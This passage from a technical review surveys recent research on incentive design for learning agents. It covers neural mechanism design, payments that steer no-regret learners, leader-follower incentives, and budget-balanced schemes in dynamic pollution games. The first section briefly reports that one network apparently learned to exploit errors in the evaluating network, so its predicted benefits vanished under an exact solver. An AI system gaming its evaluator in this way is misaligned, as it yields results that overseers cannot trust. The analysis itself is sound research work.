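| Machine scheduling | Correlated | −0.339 | −0.096 | −0.352 |
| Machine scheduling | Coarse | −0.211 | −0.050 | −0.077 |

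On average, the results are better than doing nothing in every row, but much of the predicted benefit disappears under the exact solver. With correlated equilibria, the contracts left the employer worse off in 48% of problems, and the taxes delayed the last machine in 43%. Thoma and colleagues suspect that the first network learned to exploit errors in the second. They propose continuing to train the second network on the games the first one produces.

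Computation grows with the number of joint actions, which limits the method to a few players. A planner could reduce the risk of harm by checking each proposed game with an exact solver before using it.

### Steering with payments that vanish

If a game has several equilibria, a planner may only need to move the agents from a bad one to a good one. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026) study a mediator that pays agents over T rounds. They assume only that the agents have no regret in the long run, meaning that no fixed strategy would have given an agent a noticeably better average result.

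In the game with payoffs of 10 and 1, the mediator can offer a player a small bonus b for choosing A, plus 1 more if the other player chooses B. If the other player chooses A, choosing A then yields 10 + b and choosing B yields 0. If the other player chooses B, choosing A yields 1 + b and choosing B yields 1. A is better in both cases, so the players learn to choose it. Once both do, the mediator pays only b, which it can make smaller in longer games.

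A fixed total budget is not enough to ensure that agents leave the bad equilibrium. An agent that ignored all payments would lose at most the budget, so its average loss per round would become negligible over enough rounds. It could therefore stay at the bad equilibrium and still have no regret. The budget has to grow, but it can grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average payment approaches zero.

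For games in which each player makes a single choice per round, Zhang and colleagues prove that the average payment and the distance from the target both shrink in proportion to T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds. Ignoring constants that depend on the game, both fall to a tenth after 10,000 rounds. In games with several moves, if the mediator sees only the moves that players actually make, the rate is T^(−1/8). The same reduction then takes 100 million rounds, and the largest payment the mediator may have to make in a round grows with T. To reach an equilibrium in which players randomise, the mediator also has to recommend actions.

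Payments can vanish only if the target is already an equilibrium without them. Steering could move players from an expensive link to a cheap one in the cost-sharing game, but it could not make the four drivers avoid the shortcut, because the even split is not an equilibrium without tolls. The agents in the two-agent prisoner's dilemma would also stop cooperating if the subsidy ended. Steering can therefore bring the result down to the price of stability, and any further improvement requires permanent incentives.

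### Independent followers and poor stopping points

*Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026) considers a leader and a group of followers who do not affect one another. Each follower solves its own decision problem, which the leader knows, and the leader's reward depends on the followers' joint behaviour. The leader can add payments to the followers' rewards. The followers face no social dilemma, but the leader still faces a two-level problem.

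A small example shows why gradients may fail. One follower changes its behaviour for a payment of 1, and another for a payment of 2. The leader earns 5 if one of them changes and 6 if both do. Its best plan is to pay only the first follower, for a net gain of 4. Paying both, or only the second, yields 3. But a leader that starts by paying nothing and follows the gradient continues to pay nothing, because a very small payment costs money and changes neither follower's behaviour.

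All four plans are stationary points, where a local search can stop. Wei and colleagues prove that their algorithm approaches a stationary point, but that point may not be a good one. The algorithm uses only first derivatives and adjusts the payments and the followers' policies together, while pushing each policy towards the best one available to that follower.

The method also assumes that a follower with several equally good options chooses the one the leader prefers. In the example, the first follower is indifferent at a payment of exactly 1. If it chose the other option, the leader would pay 1 and gain nothing. The price of anarchy is instead defined by the worst equilibrium.

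In a test with two robots on a six-by-six grid, the leader tried to divert both robots from their preferred goal. All runs began with payments of 2 per robot, but the results depended on the robots' initial policies. The leader's final score, after subtracting the cost of payments, was 0.07 when the robots started with their own best responses and 8.94 when they started with the policies best for the leader. In practice, a leader is more likely to meet robots that already follow their own interests, and from that starting point the method achieved almost nothing.

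### Balancing the budget while learning preferences

In many environments, actions also change the conditions under which agents act later. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that affect a shared state, such as the pollution in a sea. The state changes linearly with their actions, and each agent's cost is quadratic. At the start of each season, the agents commit to a sequence of actions that forms an equilibrium. The planner's payments depend on the state and the agents' actions, and include a fixed amount.

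If the planner knows the agents' preferences, it can make the social optimum the only equilibrium and make each season's payments sum to exactly zero. Zhang and colleagues derive a formula for every payment scheme of this form that does both. In the two-agent prisoner's dilemma, the subsidy of 1 per unit with a fee of 1/2 is one such scheme.

This kind of budget balance is weaker than D3C's, because the payments need to cancel only at the social optimum. If neither agent cooperates, the planner collects two fees and pays no subsidies. D3C mixes the agents' losses, which does not change their total, whatever the agents do. Some balanced schemes are also unfair. For example, a fee of 3/2 for agent 1 and a bonus of 1/2 for agent 2 leave agent 1 with a loss of 3/2, more than when both agents were selfish.

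If the planner does not know the preferences, it estimates them from noisy observations of past seasons and sets payments as if the estimates were correct. It also adds small random changes to the payments. Without these, it might keep seeing similar behaviour and learn little about how agents respond to other incentives. The random changes shrink over time, and so do the losses they cause.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the average excess in social cost and the average budget imbalance both approach zero, but the bounds shrink slowly. If two numbers describe the state, the best bounds fall roughly as H^(−1/5) for the excess cost and H^(−1/10) for the imbalance, where H is the number of seasons. Reducing the bounds to a tenth of their one-season values takes about 100,000 seasons for the excess cost and 10 billion for the imbalance.

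In a simulation with three countries and two polluted bodies of water, both averages approached zero. A planner without the random changes stopped improving its estimates early. The countries always played the exact equilibrium, and the planner knew how pollution spread, so the simulation tested only how the planner handles uncertainty about the countries' preferences.

### Agents that anticipate the planner

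An agent that knows how the planner learns can try to influence its own future incentives. Suppose the two agents in the prisoner's dilemma have settled at a subsidy of 1 per unit under the social-gradient flow. Each cooperates at level 1/2, which costs it 1/4 and earns it 1/2 in subsidy, so it gains 1/4 per unit of time from taking part.

If agent 1 now stops cooperating for half a unit of time, it loses 1/8. Meanwhile, the planner raises agent 1's subsidy from 1 to 2 to restore cooperation. Agent 1 then responds normally again and earns an extra 5/16 in total while the subsidy falls back towards 1. Its net gain is 3/16, and it can repeat this strategy.

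The convergence proofs for externality pricing, the social-gradient flow and the linear-quadratic method all exclude this behaviour by assuming that agents respond only to the incentives they currently face. That assumption is more plausible for simple learning programs than for companies or people who know how the planner sets its payments.
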